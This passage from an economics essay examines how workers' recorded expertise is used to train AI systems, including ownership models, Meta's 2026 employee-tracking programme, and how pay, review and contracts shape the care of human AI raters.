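Now suppose that an AI system trained on recordings of one worker can produce $80 in an empty post, and a system trained on recordings of both workers can produce $120. A post with a worker produces $100 or the AI system's output, whichever is larger. If both workers share everything they know and the employer owns the recordings, the employer gets $120 from a post with or without a worker. It then gains nothing by keeping either of them, and their second-period wage falls to zero.

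Workers who expect this can hold back their expertise. Suppose holding back lowers a worker's first-period output to $70, leaves nothing useful on record, and takes effort that is as bad for the worker as losing $5. It protects $40 of the worker's later wage if the other worker also holds back, and $10 if the other worker shares everything. Both amounts exceed $5, so both workers hold back.

The employer and each worker then have only $65 to split in the first period instead of $100. Over both periods, each worker ends up with $82.50 instead of $100, and the employer with $165 instead of $200. Both sides would gain if the employer could credibly promise not to train AI on the recordings. Employers whose workers fear a ratchet effect need a similar commitment.

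Withholding expertise protects a worker less when colleagues have already shared theirs. If withholding were as bad for a worker as losing $20, each of two workers would withhold only if the other did. A worker who expects colleagues to share may therefore share too.

### Who owns the recordings

The example can also show what happens in the second period if workers own the recordings.

| Who owns the recordings | Total output | Each worker's wage | Left for the employer |
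|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because recording is banned | $200 | $50 | $100 |
| The employer, after workers shared everything | $240 | $0 | $240 |
| Each worker owns their own | $240 | $30 | $180 |
| The workers own them jointly | $240 | $60 | $120 |

Under individual ownership, a worker who cannot agree on a wage leaves and takes their recordings with them. The employer still has the other worker, who produces $100, and can fill the empty post with an AI system trained on that other worker, which produces $80. An agreement raises total output from $180 to $240, and the worker gets half of the $60 gain.

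Each worker's recordings therefore reduce the other's wage by making the other easier to replace. If one worker's recordings alone were enough to train the better system, either worker could leave without lowering output, and both would earn nothing.

Joint ownership prevents this because if the workers refuse together, the employer has no workers and no recordings. An agreement is therefore worth the full $240, and the workers share half of it.

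Individual ownership removes the reason to hold back, since sharing more never lowers a worker's own wage. In this example, the employer would pay each worker $60 instead of $50 in the first period to get the recordings. But each worker would still receive only $90 over both periods, compared with $100 if nobody recorded anything. Cullen and colleagues prove that workers also lose if there are at least three of them, they are equally skilled, and their recordings are perfect substitutes. In that case, the employer has no reason to pay anyone extra in the first period.

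Workers prefer individual ownership. In the 2025 survey, the researchers asked participants who had seen the warning whether they supported each of three policies. A chart in the draft shows 64% in favour of individual ownership, 46% in favour of joint ownership and 46% in favour of a ban on using work data for AI, though the text gives the first figure as about 70%. Support was not very strong, as more than two-thirds would not have accepted any pay cut in exchange for individual ownership.

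### What the model leaves out

In the model, the group of workers acts as one. Real groups would have to divide the money, and an expert whose recordings are worth ten times as much as a beginner's may not accept an equal share. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause serious conflict.

In the model, workers who jointly own their data also bargain jointly over wages, and everyone stops working if there is no agreement. Workers who owned their data jointly but negotiated wages individually might gain much less.

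A more serious problem is that the example assumes the employer has no other source of data. Suppose it can buy answers from outside experts and use them to train an AI system that produces $80 in each empty post. If the two workers refuse to work or share their recordings, the employer still gets $160. An agreement with them adds only $80, so each worker earns $20. That is twice what they would earn by bargaining separately without sharing any recordings, but far less than the original $50.

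Bargaining across a whole occupation could reduce this problem. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that smaller producers of information, such as journalists and researchers, should be able to appoint representatives to negotiate with AI developers. The representatives would still have limited power if developers could buy similar material elsewhere.

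The model also assumes that workers can't move to another employer. Competition for staff would limit how far wages could fall, unless rival employers had similar AI systems. The model treats expertise as fixed too, but a worker who keeps learning about new clients and products will know things that last year's recordings don't contain.

### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI systems. The company wanted to improve its models at tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to memos seen by Reuters and relayed in Geo News' *Meta deploys surveillance software to track employees' screen activity*. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents would "primarily do the work" and employees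 would direct and review them.

Meta said it did not intend to use the data to evaluate performance. But it was also preparing to lay off about 10% of its workforce, as TechRadar's *'Simply by doing their daily work'* points out. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites a report in The Verge that Bosworth told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop.

*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that a petition organized by employees had more than 1,500 signatures by early June, when Meta began letting people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. Later that month, the company paused the whole programme for a different reason: sensitive data had become visible to staff across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). Accounts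 differ on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

The model helps explain why these employees protested instead of quietly holding back. It is hard to hide how you use a menu from software that records every click. Holding back alone would also achieve little, because one employee's clicks are a close substitute for another's. Meta loses almost nothing when one person pauses the recording for half an hour, and a right to sell one's own clicks would probably be worth very little. The company could lose much more from a joint refusal. However, none of these reports measured whether employees changed how they worked, and many who signed may have objected more to the loss of privacy than to the risk of being replaced.

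### What the employer keeps when a worker leaves

Employers can also collect expertise without monitoring software. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when people use AI assistants at work. It defines expertise capture as the absorption of workers' knowledge and judgement into AI resources that the organization controls.

In their example, a customer-support worker corrects a poor AI reply by offering the customer an approved hardship exception. The company logs the correction and later adds it to a library of good examples. It can also use the poor reply and the corrected one as a preference pair to adjust its model. The next version of the assistant may then offer similar exceptions. If the worker leaves, she still has her skill but loses the assistant she helped improve, while the company keeps using it.

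Any rule that lets workers own their data has to account for how the company uses it. A company can delete a worker's entries from a library of examples if it recorded who wrote them. Once it has trained a model on those entries, it can't easily measure or remove the worker's contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues don't think current methods for making models "unlearn" data are a realistic solution. They recommend recording who contributed what from the start and agreeing on what happens when someone leaves.

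They also reject the simple claim that the expertise belongs to the worker alone. The worker learned partly from colleagues and clients, and the company paid for the work and the software. The company also has a duty to protect customers' information.

Workers who withhold their expertise may give up a tool that makes their own work easier. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers in which an assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained the most. They also cite research that links insecurity about AI to hiding knowledge at work, so some people may hold back anyway.

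### Why contractors sell what employees might hide

A contractor who writes or grades answers for an AI company is paid directly for the recorded work, whereas for an employee the recording is a by-product of the job. The contractor can also turn down a project without losing a main job elsewhere. The company can inspect each answer, but it can't tell what the contractor has left out.

In the Communications Workers of America's survey of US data workers, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

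Workers whom an AI system could replace may still have good reason to help train it. Suppose a developer offers 1,000 tax advisers $2,000 each for a set of worked answers. If the system succeeds, each adviser will lose $10,000 in future income, whether or not they contributed. One adviser's answers raise the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, so selling them costs that adviser about $10 in expected income. All 1,000 therefore sell, the system succeeds, and each adviser ends up $8,000 worse off.

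An employee with unusual knowledge of one company's clients can protect future wages by withholding it, because the employer may have no other source. This usually doesn't work for a contractor whose knowledge is widely shared. In Cullen and colleagues' survey, people asked for less when reminded that others could supply the same data, which fits this reasoning.

Some people also contribute because they find AI useful or enjoy sharing what they know. One participant in Song and colleagues' study was happy to contribute because AI tools built on other people's knowledge had helped with their own work. Others may doubt that AI will replace them, or need the money too much to worry about it.

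Withholding expertise may not protect its value to a contractor. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studied contracts on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the types of work most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in workers' profiles predicted client demand less well after the release, while their hourly rates predicted it better. The result doesn't show that selling data to AI companies caused the change, but it suggests that freelancers can lose some of the advantage of their expertise even if they never sell such data.

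### One-off payments, royalties and job guarantees

A buyer can make sharing expertise more attractive with a one-off payment, a royalty or a job guarantee. These differ mainly in who bears the risk that the AI system will work well.

Suppose a worker's recordings have a 50% chance of producing a system that later costs her $4,000 in wages. A one-off payment of $2,000 covers her average loss, but leaves her $2,000 short if the system works and $2,000 ahead if it doesn't. A royalty that pays $4,000 only if the employer uses the system costs the employer the same on average and covers her full loss if it happens.

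One-off payments are simple, and the worker doesn't have to trust the buyer to report anything later. The bonuses that persuaded some cutters in Sialkot to demonstrate the new die were similar. With expertise, though, the worker and buyer have to agree on a price before they know how useful the expertise will be, and workers with similar knowledge may undercut one another.

A royalty requires someone to measure how often the system is used and whose knowledge it depends on. The company keeps the usage records, so it could understate what it owes. After training, it may not be able to tell how much each person contributed. It could instead pay a fixed share of revenue into a common fund, but then contributors would have less reason to provide their best work. Competition can also drive royalties down if workers negotiate them individually.

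Stronger legal rights might help workers negotiate better terms. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine possible policies. Actors have already won some protection through their union. Cullen and colleagues note that the Screen Actors Guild's 2023 contract bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

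A job guarantee addresses the fear of replacement most directly, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on the worker's knowledge. In Song and colleagues' study, eight of the 30 people asked about AI raised concerns about their employment when describing the safeguards they wanted. Several asked for a promise that the system would not replace them. The promise would also have to cover wages, because an employer with a good AI system could keep workers on but pay them less. And it would have to last long enough for workers to believe it.

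Most contractors can't get such a guarantee from the company that buys their answers. A hospital that later hires fewer dermatologists has made no agreement with the dermatologists who trained the AI system. An AI company could promise the dermatologists more rating work, but that would not protect their jobs in medicine.

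## Fixed pay, job security and trust as alternatives to sharper incentives

A rater who wants to keep their job has a reason to work carefully even without a bonus, because they could lose the job for careless work. But this reason is weak if the company rarely notices careless work, or if the rater expects the job to end soon anyway.

### What a job has to be worth

Suppose cutting corners saves a rater effort worth e, and the company catches it with probability q and ends the contract. If keeping the job is worth V more to the rater than the best alternative, the rater does better to work carefully when

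q·V ≥ e.

With e = $5 and q = 10%, the job must be worth at least $50 more than the alternative. That is about $17 a day if the project will last three more days, or $1 a day if it will last fifty.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, used this condition to explain why unemployment persists. In their model, a worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being fired, so employers pay more than the going wage to give workers something to lose. When all employers do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes losing a job costly. The lowest daily wage that keeps a worker honest is

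w = u + e + (b + r)·e/q,

where u is the value of a day without the job, b is the daily chance that the job ends for some unrelated reason, and r is the interest rate. The last term is the premium that gives the worker something to lose. The table leaves out interest and assumes that cutting corners saves $5 a day.

| Average time until the job ends anyway | Daily premium if the company catches 10% of careless days | Daily premium if it catches 50% |
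|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $16.67 | $3.33 |
| 10 days | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 days | $1.00 | $0.20 |

A company that can cancel a rater's contract at any time therefore has to pay a much higher premium, or check much more of the work, to get the same care. The threat of removal can still be strong for a rater with no other income, but it has little effect on one who expects the project to end next week.

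A fixed end date also weakens the incentive from a wage premium, because with ten days left, a premium of $1 a day gives the rater only $10 to lose. The company could instead hold back $50 until the end of the project. But if it lowers daily pay to cover the $50, a new rater is no better off than they would be elsewhere and has nothing to lose at first. Akerlof and Katz compare deferred pay with higher wages and find that, in several simplified cases, a firm saves money by paying a wage premium rather than accepting poor effort early in the contract. The rater would also have to trust the company not to end the project just before the $50 was due.

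Benefits can also make a job worth keeping. Only 23% of the US data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey got health insurance from their employer, so most would not lose coverage if they lost the work.

### What happened when crowdworkers earned more

If higher pay makes a job more worth keeping, it should improve the work. Early experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had mixed results. Mason and Watts (2009) asked workers to put shuffled traffic-camera images in the right order and paid them different amounts, up to 10 cents a set. Better-paid workers completed more sets but did not sort the images more accurately. They also thought the work deserved more money, so they may not have felt better paid than the others.

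Ho, Suri and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that more money could improve quality. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would get an extra $1 however well they did, and these workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who got only the 50 cents. A $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found had the same effect, but the average payment was $0.97 instead of $1.50 because not everyone earned the bonus.

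Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because Mechanical Turk workers always risk having their work rejected, which leaves them unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Suppose a worker believes that careful proofreading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. Being careful then raises the worker's expected pay by 7.5 cents if the job pays 50 cents, and by 22.5 cents if it pays $1.50. This applies the condition for a job worth keeping to a single task. Workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised the basic payment to anyone who found at least one.

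This may also explain why Mason and Watts got a different result. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier experiments had either easy tasks or instructions that told them what the buyer expected, so higher pay gave them less reason to do extra work to avoid rejection.

Gratitude is another possible explanation for the better work. To test it, Ho and colleagues invited 800 workers on Mechanical Turk to look for differences between pairs of pictures. Performance did not detectably differ between workers who learned of an extra dollar only after accepting the job and those who knew from the start that it paid $1.50. Gilchrist and others had found that hourly workers on another platform did better work after a surprise raise from $3 to $4. But those jobs took three hours, while Ho's took about nine minutes, and workers may need longer to develop loyalty to an employer.

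### When a quality bonus helps

In the picture task, a $1 bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right produced better work than any of the other payments. In proofreading, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. A bonus that required workers to find every mistake the others had found brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

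Ho and colleagues found no significant improvement from bonuses on two other tasks. Workers who transcribed handwriting already got about 95% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed heavily accented speech got only about 75% right, but more effort apparently didn't help them understand it. A rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to judge an answer has the same problem, and needs training or a different assignment rather than a larger bonus.

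The researchers recommend a small trial with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer produce better work. If they don't, a quality bonus probably won't help. If they do, a bonus may still not help, since slower workers may do better only because they are more conscientious.

These experiments were run before workers could have a chatbot do tasks such as finding spelling mistakes. Recent work offers more advice than new evidence. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, treats fair base pay as essential. It suggests using bonuses to encourage particular behaviour, such as explaining a decision in depth, but warns that large bonuses may not improve the work. *Counting on Consensus* adds that a bonus's effect depends on how hard the task is and how clear the standards are. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have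 compared pay levels or contract lengths for people who judge AI answers.

### When control or a small payment backfires

Closer control can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. In a laboratory experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), participants playing workers chose how much to sacrifice to benefit participants playing employers. The employer could first require a minimum amount. This prevented very low contributions, but many workers gave less than they would have without the requirement, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

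A small payment can have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers raised their scores, but a very small one led to lower scores than no bonus. One explanation is that the small payment made students less interested in doing well for its own sake, though psychologists disagree about this.

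Later evidence suggests that these effects are real but limited. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated parts of the Falk and Kosfeld experiment four times and again found that some people reacted badly to control, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little sign of such harm. Workers did put in more effort in return for kindness, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

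The 5-cent bonus on Mechanical Turk did little good, but Ho and colleagues did not find that it made the work clearly worse. People who are already working for money may be less likely than students to see a small bonus as an insult. The greater risk for AI companies is a control that careful raters resent but careless ones can easily avoid. For example, software that checks whether a rater is typing cannot detect whether the rater has read the answers.

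### Hourly pay with sampled review

A fixed fee per comparison encourages raters to rush and is unfair when some items take much longer than others. Hourly pay removes this reason to rush but doesn't give raters a reason to be careful, so the company also needs to review some of their work.

Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of ratings and recognize half of the careless ones they check. They have only a 2.5% chance of catching any one careless rating, but about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 40 careless ratings. If reviewing an item takes as long as rating it and reviewers earn the same as raters, this adds 5% to the wage bill, or more if the reviewers are higher-paid experts.

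Some raters on hourly pay may work slowly or claim extra hours. A generous time limit would catch extreme cases without punishing raters who get a difficult item. A strict limit would bring back the pressure to rush and the unpaid work some raters do to hide how long a task took. No intermediary appears to have published a test of how removing target times affects the ratings.

### Longer contracts

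A longer contract gives raters more to lose by being careless, and guaranteed weekly hours mean they don't have to race each other for tasks. The company keeps the right to end the contract for poor work, because a rater who could never lose the job would have little to fear from a review.

The main cost of guaranteed hours is paying people when there is no work. If a company guarantees 30 hours a week at $40 an hour but has only 24 hours of work, it pays $1,200 for 24 hours, or $50 per hour worked. It could reduce this cost by training raters for several projects, though a chemist usually can't do rating work that requires a lawyer.

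Longer contracts can make other problems worse. Raters who expect to stay have more reason to hide how fast they can work if the company might shorten its targets later. They also have more reason to agree with a reviewer whose opinion could affect their future. The company could reduce the first problem by fixing the rate and target for the whole contract. The formula from Shapiro and Stiglitz supports longer contracts in theory, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with raters.

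### Appeals against rejected work

The threat of removal encourages care only if careless raters are more likely to lose the job than careful ones. In the first example, the company never removed a careful rater by mistake. Suppose instead that it removes 10% of careless raters and 6% of careful ones. Careful work then lowers the risk by only four percentage points, so the job must be worth $125, rather than $50, to justify $5 of effort.

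If appeals reduced these figures to 9% and 1%, the difference would be eight percentage points and the job would need to be worth only $62.50. Therefore, a fair appeal can make the threat of removal more effective. Raters who trusted the process would also have less reason to guard against imagined causes of removal, such as taking slightly too long on a hard task.

Appeals take up reviewers' time, and careless raters may use them too. A company that accepted nearly every appeal to save time would weaken the threat, much as promising to pay Mechanical Turk workers for finding one spelling mistake made them less careful.

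Explaining the standard more clearly would help raters decide when to appeal, but it can also show them how little they need to do. In the proofreading study, workers who had to find at least five mistakes to earn the bonus found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others found. Each article had 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were almost the same. These experiments changed the payment rules, though, and did not test an appeals process.

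### Notice of rate changes

An unexpected pay cut can lead people to quit or put in less effort. *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale* describes a field experiment with students working in a library, in which a wage cut lowered output by more than 20% and an equal raise did not increase it.

Online workers who can leave at any time may respond differently. Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023), in *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 15 cents for each image of German text they transcribed. After six images, the researchers randomly raised the rate to 18 cents, cut it to 12, or left it unchanged, without giving a reason. Workers whose rate fell were 18 percentage points more likely to quit immediately than those whose rate stayed the same. Those who got a raise were 8.5 points less likely to quit. Accuracy was about 97% in every group. Because workers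 were paid by the image, they had less chance to punish the employer by slowing down, so unhappy workers mostly left.

The reason for a pay cut may also matter. In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks*, Chen and Horton paid workers 10 cents for each of three paragraphs they transcribed, then offered most of them 3 cents for a fourth.

| Offer for the fourth paragraph | Workers | Share who did it |
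|---|---|---|
| 10 cents again | 23 | 74% |
| 3 cents, with no reason | 17 | 41% |
| 3 cents, because workers get faster with practice | 25 | 68% |
| 3 cents, because some others accept it | 25 | 64% |
| 3 cents, because the employer wants to pay as little as possible | 23 | 30% |
| 3 cents, marked on the next task without asking whether to continue | 26 | 100% |

Workers seem to have cared about more than the money, though the groups were small. Those who continued after hearing the selfish reason made more errors than those who continued after getting no reason, even after adjusting for their earlier accuracy. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because only about seven people continued in each of these two groups.

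The explanation that workers get faster with practice was one of the most acceptable, but an employer who used it repeatedly would create a ratchet effect. This effect could not occur here because the workers had already finished the paragraphs that revealed their speed.

The last row of the table also shows why a company might avoid drawing attention to a pay cut. Everyone continued when the lower rate simply appeared on the next task, though some may have thought they had to finish that task to be paid for the first three. Clear notice gives people a real choice, and some will leave.

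None of these experiments tested advance notice, because workers learned about the change only when it took effect. Several days' warning would let raters look for other work, but it could also encourage them to rush. If pay will fall from $21 to $16 an hour on Monday, each hour a rater works before then earns an extra $5. A company could avoid this by applying the lower rate only to new projects.
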